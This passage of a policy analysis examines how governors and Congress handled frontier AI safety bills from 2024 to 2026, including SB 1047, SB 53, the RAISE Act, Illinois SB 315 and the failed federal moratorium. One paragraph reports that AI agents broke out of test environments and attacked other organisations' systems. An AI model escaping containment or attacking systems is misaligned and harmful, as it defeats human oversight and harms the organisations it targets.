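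Considerable evidence counts against industry pressure as the explanation for the veto. The industry was divided, with Musk in favour and Anthropic uncommitted. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the matter belonged to the federal government. He signed 17 other AI bills in those weeks. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their generative AI. IAPP notes that it applies to any generative AI system created since the start of 2022, so it covers small developers as well as large ones, which is consistent with Newsom's complaint about size thresholds. Li was an obvious person to consult whatever she thought of the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was also an adviser.

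The fears about innovation in Newsom's veto message match what companies had been telling him. Their lobbying may have persuaded him, or he may have already agreed with them. Either would have led to the same veto and much the same message.

#### Members of Congress

Pelosi was the best known of at least nine California Democrats in the US House who opposed the bill. Others included Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, whose districts lie in or near Silicon Valley. It is uncertain whether their opposition affected the governor's decision, since his veto message did not mention them.

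The most likely effect of Pelosi's opposition was to make a veto safer for Newsom. A Democratic governor who vetoes a bill opposed only by Republicans and companies may look as if he has changed sides. With Pelosi against SB 1047, Newsom could veto it and stay well within the range of opinion in his party. This is an inference from his position, and it would apply equally to a governor who disliked the bill on its merits.

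#### His own ambitions

Newsom was widely discussed as a future presidential candidate, and some supporters of the bill suspected that he did not want to offend technology companies and donors. This explanation has the weakest evidence, because it relies on a guess about his motive that no letter or remark of his from the period supports.

National ambition could as easily have led to a signature, since a national candidate might have wanted to sign a bill with Hollywood's support and, by one poll, the approval of nearly 80 per cent of voters. The veto is therefore weak evidence of ambition.

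### Whether a larger margin would have saved the bill

That autumn, Newsom also vetoed bills that had passed with enough votes to override a veto, which SB 1047 had not. The clearest comparison is SB 542, which he vetoed on the same day as SB 1047 and which would have exempted certain wildfire settlements from tax. It was an urgency measure, so it had passed with at least as many votes as an override needs. He wrote that he wholeheartedly supported its intent, but he vetoed it because he thought it belonged in the budget. A day earlier he had vetoed another urgency measure, SB 1119, which would have given four hospitals more time to make their buildings safe in an earthquake.

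SB 966, a drug pricing bill also written by Wiener, is a closer match in other ways. It too regulated a powerful industry, and Newsom vetoed it on policy grounds the day before he vetoed SB 1047. SB 966 got 70 Assembly votes with none against, but that neither prevented the veto nor led to an override. SB 1047 got 54 votes and had far more opponents, so its support seems unlikely to have done either.

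These comparisons are strong evidence that the threat of an override would not have deterred Newsom even if the bill had received six more Assembly votes. He knew that no override had succeeded for more than 40 years and that the houses would have to reconvene to attempt one. The comparisons are weaker evidence that the extra votes would not have persuaded him. He described himself as undecided, and he might have taken a vote of 60 to 5 as a sign that the bill was moderate or that a veto would annoy more of his party, though this can't be tested with a single bill.

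To win over six more members, the sponsors would also probably have had to change the bill again, perhaps to meet the concerns of Democrats such as Irwin or Petrie-Norris. Newsom might then have signed it because the changes brought it closer to what he would accept, not because 54 members had voted for it.

In practice, SB 1047 needed a majority of each house and Newsom's consent, and nobody outside his office seems to have known in time what he would accept. One veto cannot show what that was, but his response to a second bill could help distinguish the explanations. He should have refused another bill that relied on size thresholds if he truly objected to them, but accepted one with lighter duties if he mainly wanted to spare the industry. Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it.

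## Frontier AI bills that governors signed or reshaped

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI safety laws. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill in March 2025, but it covered automated decisions about individuals rather than frontier AI.

| Bill | Final passing votes | Votes to override | Governor's stated position before passage | Result |
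|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | 54 and 27 | None on the bill | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | 54 and 27 | None on the bill, but he had commissioned the report behind it | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Assembly 119–22, Senate 58–1 | 100 and 42 | None known; she asked for a rewrite after passage | Signed on agreed changes, December 2025 |
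| Illinois SB 315 | House at least 60, Senate 52–5 | 71 and 36 | None known; a state agency had asked for amendments | Signed, July 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | House just over 50, Senate 21–19 | 67 and 27 if all are present | None known | Vetoed, March 2025 |

The Illinois House figure is the minimum for passage, a majority of its 118 members.

Taken alone, the table suggests that the margin matters. Governors vetoed the two bills that fell short of the votes needed to override a veto and signed those that exceeded that number, assuming the Illinois House vote was similar to the Illinois Senate's. But governors also influenced the text of the bills in California, before the final vote, and in New York, after it.

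### SB 53 and the governor's expert group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of academics and other experts. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May. That version dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the main safety duties in July, after the group published its final report in June.

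In *SB 53* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener made a smaller claim, telling the committee that he had incorporated aspects of the report, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript.

Most of the duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents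 within 15 days.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework, but the company decides what the framework contains, and the bill sets no standard that the safety measures must meet. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care to prevent critical harms, a means of shutting a model down, and yearly audits.

The sponsors narrowed SB 53 further in its last weeks. The committee's staff attributed the following changes to opponents' concerns:

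- The bill lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The largest civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will make recommendations to the legislature instead.
- Some kinds of safety incident now count only if they cause actual harm.
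- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.

SB 53, the law Newsom signed, directly answers only one of the objections he gave in his 2024 veto message. He had objected that a size threshold would miss small but dangerous models, and SB 53 still misses them because its thresholds are based on computing power and revenue. He had also wanted rules to depend on where and how a system is used, which SB 53 does not do. The objection it does answer concerned evidence. In its signing announcement, the California Governor's Office (2025) described the working group's report as an empirical, science-based analysis, which is close to what Newsom had said was missing in 2024.

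Size was therefore not a decisive objection, or at least not one that Newsom held to. Two explanations remain for why he signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill. SB 53 was backed by a report he had requested, and its duties were lighter. Because both differences came in the same bill, his signature is not enough to tell how much each one mattered.

#### How the legislature voted

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, according to the official journal of the California State Assembly. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 29 to 8, according to the vote history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a Senate floor analysis prepared before the roll call was available, gives the Assembly vote as 45 to 7. Some accounts wrongly attribute the 29 to 8 vote to the Assembly, where 29 ayes would not be enough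 to pass a bill.

SB 53 received five more votes than an override requires in the Assembly and two more in the Senate. The Senate vote was almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047, so the difference in support for the two bills was in the Assembly.

Matching the names in the Assembly's roll call to parties shows that 55 Democrats and four Republicans voted for the bill and seven Republicans voted against it. Fourteen members did not vote, although 13 of them had voted on the previous bill. Members were again avoiding a position, but this time only five of them were Democrats.

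Nine of the 16 Democrats who had not voted for SB 1047 were still in the Assembly, and seven of them voted for SB 53, including Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, who had all voted no in 2024. Jasmeet Bains, who had also voted no, did not vote on SB 53. The switches suggest that the milder text won over members who had disliked the first bill, though Newsom's involvement and Anthropic's endorsement may also have made a yes vote easier.

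#### What Newsom had signalled

Newsom made no public promise to sign. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) reported that his decision was still open five days after passage. Six days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025), he told an audience in New York that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance", but he did not name it and his office would not confirm which one he meant.

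Newsom's administration had been more engaged in private. In the signing announcement from the California Governor's Office, Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". The sponsors therefore had information they had lacked in 2024, because a group Newsom had chosen had published a report and they could negotiate with his staff while the houses were still amending the bill. Cameron and McCarty's models predict fewer vetoes when legislators know what an executive will accept, and SB 53 fits that prediction.

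### The RAISE Act's chapter amendments

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is the clearest case of veto bargaining among frontier AI bills. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. It passed in June 2025 by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Those votes exceeded the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto, by 19 in the Assembly and 16 in the Senate.

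Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, took nearly all the time that New York law allowed her to act on the bill, while technology companies lobbied against it. She first proposed replacing almost the entire text with one modelled on California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides settled on a version that started from SB 53 but kept some stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature would pass the agreed changes in the new year through a second bill, known as a chapter amendment.

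| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after the changes | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
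| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

The legislature's largest concession was dropping the ban on release, the only provision that could have made it unlawful to put a dangerous model on the market. Without it, the RAISE Act became mainly a disclosure law, like SB 53. The penalties also fell by 90 percent.

Legislators also kept or gained some provisions. Companies must describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will oversee the law. Companies must report serious incidents within three days, compared with about two weeks in California. By April 2026 New York had finalised the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

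#### Why a large majority did not protect the text

Hochul could have killed the bill by letting the year end without signing it. A legislature cannot override a pocket veto, so the 119 and 58 votes for the bill would not have helped. The sponsors could have passed a new bill in 2026, but it would also have gone to Hochul.

Chapter amendments also change who makes the offers. In the setter model, only the legislature does. On the strictness scale used earlier, existing law is at 0, the governor prefers 3 and the sponsors prefer 8, so the sponsors can get a law just under 6. If the governor makes the final offer instead, the governor can propose 3, and the sponsors will accept because they prefer any law between 0 and 8 to none. If both sides make offers, the result should fall between 3 and 6.

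New York's result is consistent with that. Hochul first proposed something close to California's law, and the final version is somewhat stricter. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured Hochul's or the sponsors' positions.

The concessions may have been smaller than they look. New York governors often sign bills subject to agreed changes, so legislators can vote for a strong text in June knowing that the governor will soften it by December. If that happened here, the 58 to 1 vote overstates how many senators wanted the ban on release to become law. The sponsors may also have asked for more than they expected to keep.

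The arrangement depends on trust, since the governor signs first and the legislature amends afterwards. But legislators have a reason to keep their word, because they will have to deal with the same governor on every later bill. A similar concern may discourage overrides in California, whereas here it helps a bill become law.

Federal policy may also have affected the timing. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a national policy of light regulation. A law resembling California's made New York somewhat less open to the complaint that every state was writing different rules, though Hochul had asked for the California model before the order.

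### Illinois and SB 315

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026. Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans voted for it. Governor J. B. Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it in July. Overriding a veto in Illinois takes only three-fifths of each house, which is 71 of 118 members in the House and 36 of 59 in the Senate. Democrats had enough seats in both houses to override a veto without Republican votes.

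SB 315 largely copies California's and New York's laws, including their $500 million revenue threshold, but it also requires outside audits. Shaw Local reports that the audits became the main point of dispute. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called them an expensive requirement. He also complained that Illinois was breaking a principle that the first three states should follow one framework. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the text to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor.

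The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, then amended the bill in response to requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a nonprofit called Secure AI and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The amendments defined who may carry out an audit and what it must include, postponed the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028, and clarified that the bill creates no civil liability.

The agency's involvement is the best available evidence of the governor's position. It is part of the state's executive branch and answers to Pritzker, so his administration was helping to write the bill before the Senate voted. This suggests that the administration was trying to make the bill workable rather than stop it, though it does not show that Pritzker had agreed to sign.

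Illinois also lets its governor seek changes formally, rather than by agreement as Hochul did, by returning a bill with specific changes that each house can accept by a simple majority. Pritzker did not need this power for SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic had both testified in favour of the bill, and OpenAI said it wanted matching state laws to create a national standard for the most capable models.

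Illinois best supports the idea that margins matter, because it has the lowest override threshold and a very large Senate majority, and the audits survived. But the governor and the legislature had no visible conflict, so the override power may not have affected the outcome.

### California's audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two California bills on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, a year after the sponsors of SB 53 had cut audits from that bill. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to approve and regulate independent organisations that evaluate the risks of AI systems, with criteria due by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess.

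The two laws set rules for auditors but do not seem to require frontier developers to hire one, because Newsom was still asking how to do that nine days later. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend legal changes that would require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks on their safety frameworks. He also asked for advice on a "kill switch" for emergencies and on wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a system. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), some of these measures were in the bill he had vetoed. He set a deadline of 16 November and raised the possibility of a special session before he left office.

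Newsom's position had changed in two years, but the override rules and the legislature's reluctance to override vetoes had not, so the events of that summer more likely explain the change. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that the technology could kill everyone. Newsom's order asks for recommendations, which commits him to much less than signing a bill would, and he issued it with under four months left in office.

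The sequence also bears on the worry that a weak first law blocks a stronger one later. The simple model predicts this only if everyone's preferences stay fixed, and Newsom's changed. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, raised the same issue about SB 315 with Capitol News Illinois, asking whether such laws will lead to stronger ones or make modest standards the long-term norm. Within a year of SB 53, California had added rules for auditors but had not yet required any company to undergo an audit.

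### Virginia and HB 2094

Virginia's HB 2094 would have imposed duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Its main purpose was to prevent discrimination. It was not a frontier AI safety bill, but it passed through the same stages.

Democrats held 51 of 100 seats in the House of Delegates and 21 of 40 in the Senate, and the bill passed narrowly, by 21 votes to 19 in the Senate. Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He argued that it would discourage investment and new jobs and burden small firms most, and that existing laws protected consumers.

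The legislature did not override the veto because supporters lacked the votes. With every member present, an override in Virginia takes 67 delegates and 27 senators. Even if every Democrat had voted for it, the sponsors would have needed 16 Republican delegates and six Republican senators to vote against their own governor. This is a common obstacle under divided government. In California, by contrast, the majority party has enough seats to override vetoes but does not do so.

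Youngkin could have returned HB 2094 with amendments, which a simple majority of each house could then have accepted. He vetoed it outright, which suggests that he did not want a modified version. The veto also shows that a governor may reject a bill even if it regulates AI by its use, as Newsom had recommended. Youngkin's complaints about innovation and small companies resembled opponents' complaints about SB 1047.

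### Whether margins or governors explain the results

Margins and results match neatly in the table, but it covers only five bills. If the margin made no difference and two of the five were going to fail, there would be a one in ten chance that those two were exactly the ones without a veto-proof margin. That is too high to rule out coincidence, and the calculation again assumes a large majority in the Illinois House.

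Large majorities did not deter Newsom from vetoing bills on drug prices and wildfire settlements in 2024, so there is little reason to think that a margin of five spare Assembly votes directly deterred him from a veto on AI.

SB 1047 and SB 53 had nearly the same final vote in the Senate, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The RAISE Act's votes stayed at 119 and 58 while its content changed because of Hochul's demands. In both cases the majority stayed about the same and the outcome varied with what the governor wanted.

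A milder text probably explains much of the remaining pattern. When Wiener reduced the duties, he gained votes in the Assembly and brought the bill closer to what Newsom would accept. The large majority and the signature would then both result from that concession, and neither would have caused the other. The RAISE Act is the exception. It won the largest share of votes in the Senate column while its text was still strong, and New York's governor then rewrote it.

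The governor's position is hard to measure, however. For most of these bills, the best evidence of what a governor would accept is what the governor signed, so using it to explain the signature is circular. Only SB 53 had a substantial public signal in advance, the working group's report. The sponsors followed the report and the governor signed the bill, but one successful prediction is weak evidence.

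The signed bills also had more company support than SB 1047, which most of the large developers opposed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while some OpenAI executives still argued against state rules. Both companies backed New York's final law and testified for SB 315. KQED headlined its report on SB 53 *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Companies may have influenced the governors, or both may have preferred the lighter duties.

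None of the signed bills had unanimous company support. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 to the end, and three other business groups opposed it unless the sponsors amended it again. A bill can therefore survive organised industry opposition if a leading developer supports it. Newsom remained open to industry objections after signing SB 53. Two weeks later he vetoed AB 1064, on chatbots for children, after technology companies had fought it, as the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reported.

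Public concern rose over the same period, but mostly in the summer of 2026. It can help explain California's audit laws and Newsom's order, but not the signing of SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025 or the Illinois Senate vote in May 2026.

These cases also leave out the bills that governors' objections stopped in committee, which have no passing votes to compare.

It seems that the governor's consent was necessary in every case and that no legislature obtained a law against the governor's wishes. It is unclear whether a veto-proof majority improves the terms. New York's sponsors kept a few provisions stricter than California's, and their majority may have helped, or Hochul may not have minded those provisions. The evidence would be stronger if a governor had publicly opposed a frontier AI bill backed by well over two-thirds of both houses in a state where overrides are common, but that has not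 happened.

### Governors taking office in January 2027

The elections of 3 November 2026 changed whose approval bills will need in many states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, giving them 30, and won full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress.

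When one party controls both houses and the governorship, its bills avoid the problem that HB 2094 faced in Virginia, a narrow majority and a governor of the other party. Virginia's governorship had already changed parties in January 2026, when the Democrat Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin. A governor can still block or reshape a bill from their own party, as happened with SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, where Democrats controlled both houses and the governorship. Many of the winning candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, which are separate issues from frontier safety.

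In California, Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom, who could not run again. Becerra, a Democrat, served 24 years in the US House and was then California's attorney general and President Biden's health secretary, according to CBS News. In the Los Angeles Times' *Becerra prepares to take helm as governor with few political debts* (2026), Democratic and Republican strategists remark that he has made few commitments and that few organisations backed him early.

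Becerra's statements on AI are general. During the campaign his spokesperson said that California "cannot accept technology that poses catastrophic risks to public safety". He promised firm guardrails, active enforcement of existing safety laws and stronger standards as the technology develops. The spokesperson did not commit him to requiring kill switches or outside monitoring, the measures in Newsom's order, when asked about them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) also reports that Encode AI, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, gave money to his campaign and was "cautiously optimistic" about him. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047, endorsed Becerra.

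After the election, Becerra met with Speaker Robert Rivas and Senate President pro Tem Monique Limón and discussed AI among other subjects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's contemplative governor-elect still mulling over how to lower prices, provide healthcare* (2026). None of the three announced an AI proposal.

Becerra has been more specific about how he would work with the legislature. He told the television station KCRA that he would go to legislators early, so that they would not "find out at the end that I didn't like what they were doing". Wiener complained of almost exactly this kind of late notice on SB 1047. If Becerra keeps to his plan, sponsors will learn his limits while they can still amend a bill. That should mean fewer vetoes but not necessarily stronger laws, because sponsors will have no reason to send him a bill that goes beyond those limits.

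Becerra may also object to things that Newsom let pass. Sirat Attapit, who directed legislative affairs for him when he was attorney general, said he had his staff mark a bill as a cost to the state even if it needed only a few thousand dollars a year (Jefferson Public Radio, *New governor begins the 'Becerra era' by making nice with Capitol Democrats*, 2026). A developer-funded oversight office like New York's might suit him better than one that relies on the state budget.

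The first frontier AI bills of his term will probably reach him in September 2027, near the end of the first year of a two-year session. If he vetoes one, the legislature will have until early March 2028 to override him, without having to reconvene.

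## The filibuster and AI measures in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, and no frontier AI safety bill seems to have reached a cloture vote, the 60-vote step that ends a filibuster. The bills stalled earlier, when one senator objected to fast-tracking them or when negotiators could not agree on a text. In the most lopsided Senate vote on AI regulation, in July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have penalised states for regulating AI.

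### Objections to unanimous consent

In September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill would require companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch for shutting a model down in an emergency. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy feared that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, could in the worst case put a model beyond effective human control.

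Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which ended the attempt. According to Anews, a Turkish news channel, Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

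In the same month, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a Democratic bill on access to AI models before their release.

Neither objection shows how the Senate would have voted. Kennedy's bill might have had 80 supporters or 30. A sponsor blocked by an objection can still ask the majority leader to schedule the bill normally, but that takes at least one cloture vote and usually several days of the Senate's time, which leaders give to few bills. Paul objected to a bill from his own party, so opinion on AI safety does not simply follow party lines.

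### The Cruz and Klobuchar talks

In December 2024, before he became chairman, Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans kept several AI bills out of must-pass spending and defence legislation. One of the bills would have given legal authority to the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Axios (2024) described the bills as broadly bipartisan and backed by industry, but Cruz saw them as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation.

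As chairman, Cruz considered holding a committee session on AI bills on 29 July 2026. He told Politico that he wanted to move bills with "a real chance of passing into law". IAPP reported that he would probably need the administration's approval before taking up a larger package. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), he cancelled a session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

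By September Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. LaCasse (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the reason. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* gave the terms under discussion:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them so as to prevent catastrophic risks.
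- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain of these risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

The first term resembles the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047, and the second goes further than any of the state laws that governors have signed. A few days later, negotiators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

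The talks faltered within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go, after Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns in public. Stan identifies the main dispute as who would run the safety tests. The negotiators also had little time, since the House was due to sit for only one week before the November election and the Senate for about three. By 16 September the chance to act before the election had nearly gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

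On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November he told the Associated Press that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

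### Whether the 60-vote rule has stopped a bill

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey dated 18 November, describes several frontier safety bills but mentions no Senate floor vote on any of them. The closest AI-related measure was a bill on construction permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, 13 votes more than the 60 needed for cloture. The vote shows that a bill touching on AI can attract many votes from both parties, but electricity prices are a more familiar subject than catastrophic risk.

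The filibuster can also stop a bill without a vote, because a leader who expects to lose has little reason to call one. Truthout's *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage* reports that in 2021 and 2022 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, never held a vote on several bills the House had passed, including a labour bill he had introduced himself, because of the threat of a filibuster. The lack of cloture votes on frontier AI therefore does not show whether the filibuster has made a difference.

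The filibuster was the obstacle to a bill if 51 to 59 senators supported it, but with fewer supporters the bill would have failed anyway. No reliable count of supporters exists for any frontier safety bill, partly because the September negotiators never published a text.

The House has no filibuster, so it offers indirect evidence of how much the filibuster matters. Its two main frontier AI bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, had not left committee by late November 2026, four months after their introduction. They needed only a simple majority to pass the House, so something other than a filibuster there held them back. House leaders may have ignored the bills because they expected them to fail in the Senate, but the House often passes bills that have no chance in the Senate.

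Cruz's behaviour is better evidence that the rule has some effect. Republicans had a majority on his committee and could have approved a bill alone, yet he waited for an agreement with Democrats. Republicans began that Congress with 53 Senate seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats for cloture, and Cruz said he wanted bills that could become law. But he also had reason to wait for the administration's approval, which suggests that the presidential veto was affecting his plans too. The rule probably influenced who took part in the talks. There is little sign that it decided their outcome, since the negotiators disagreed about the bill's contents before anyone needed to find 60 votes.

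Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027, so Cruz will no longer control what the Commerce Committee considers. If a committee then approves a frontier AI bill and a cloture vote on it fails with 56 or 57 ayes, the 60-vote rule will have visibly stopped it.

### The moratorium of 2025

The 60-vote rule also protects state AI laws, because a federal bill to displace them normally needs 60 votes. In 2025, supporters of such a bill tried to avoid that requirement by using budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill, and Cruz took charge of the Senate version.

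The Byrd rule was an obstacle for Cruz, because a plain ban on state AI laws has no obvious effect on the budget. He therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding, so that states that regulated AI would risk losing grants for broadband and AI. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired. The bill contained $500 million for AI deployment, but advocacy groups warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. The warning brought closer scrutiny from the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules.

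The change gave states a reason to object to the provision's effect on their budgets as well as their laws. Texas had just passed an AI law that was due to take effect in 2026. Days before the vote, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, had called the provision "federal overreach".

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the provision's most outspoken critic in her party. On Sunday 29 June she agreed with Cruz on a shorter version, which would have lasted five years and exempted laws that protected children online or people's names, images and likenesses. But states would have had to prove that an exempted law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Axios (2025). Campaigners said Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists as a result. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next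 day and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July.

The 99 votes overstate the opposition, because they include Cruz, who had written the provision. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so with everyone voting they needed four Republicans to reach 51 and remove the moratorium. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) counted at least four on record against it by the evening before the vote: Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Paul. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, its remaining supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina did.

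If Blackburn had kept to the deal and no other Republican had broken ranks, the amendment would have had 50 votes and failed on the tie. Andrews, writing for IAPP, also reported that the five-year version had momentum until she withdrew. Republicans had been divided for weeks, so others might have broken ranks anyway, but the measure that lost 99 to 1 was perhaps one senator away from surviving.

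The filibuster contributed only indirectly to the moratorium's defeat, because the vote took place under rules that bypass it. It pushed the moratorium into a budget bill, where the Byrd rule forced Cruz to rewrite it in a form that drew more opposition. The 99 to 1 vote is therefore poor evidence that the Senate would reject every form of preemption. Many of the 99 senators might support preemption combined with federal safety duties.

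### Later attempts to displace state laws

Supporters of preemption have kept trying, through executive action as well as bills.

| Date | Vehicle | Intended effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget reconciliation bill | Withhold federal grants from states that regulate AI | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Annual defence bill | Displace state AI laws | Negotiators left it out |
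| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | Signed |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Ask Congress for a single national standard | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Freeze state laws for three years | FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Treat laws like Colorado's as displaced where they conflict with federal rules | Commission sought comments |
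| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state duties on developers in three areas | In committee |
| September 2026 | Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Stop states enforcing laws on certain catastrophic risks | Talks stalled |

Lawmakers often try to attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. The bill needs 60 votes for cloture like other legislation, so attaching a preemption clause does not lower the threshold. It does make the clause harder to oppose, because a senator who dislikes it has to vote against military funding to stop it. Republican leaders also need Democratic votes to pass a defence bill, and Democrats could withhold them. House Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill in early December 2025, and the executive order followed days later.

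The fight over AI in the next defence bill was about chips. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push in November 2026 to add limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed it. Congress can therefore add AI measures to the defence bill if both parties' leaders support them.

Executive action avoids Congress but has limited legal force. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission can override state law without a statute.

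Pressure from Washington can still change state laws. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026 after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, before any court had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate without a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) treats the letter as a cause of the bill's failure, which is plausible, though bills die in state senates for many reasons.

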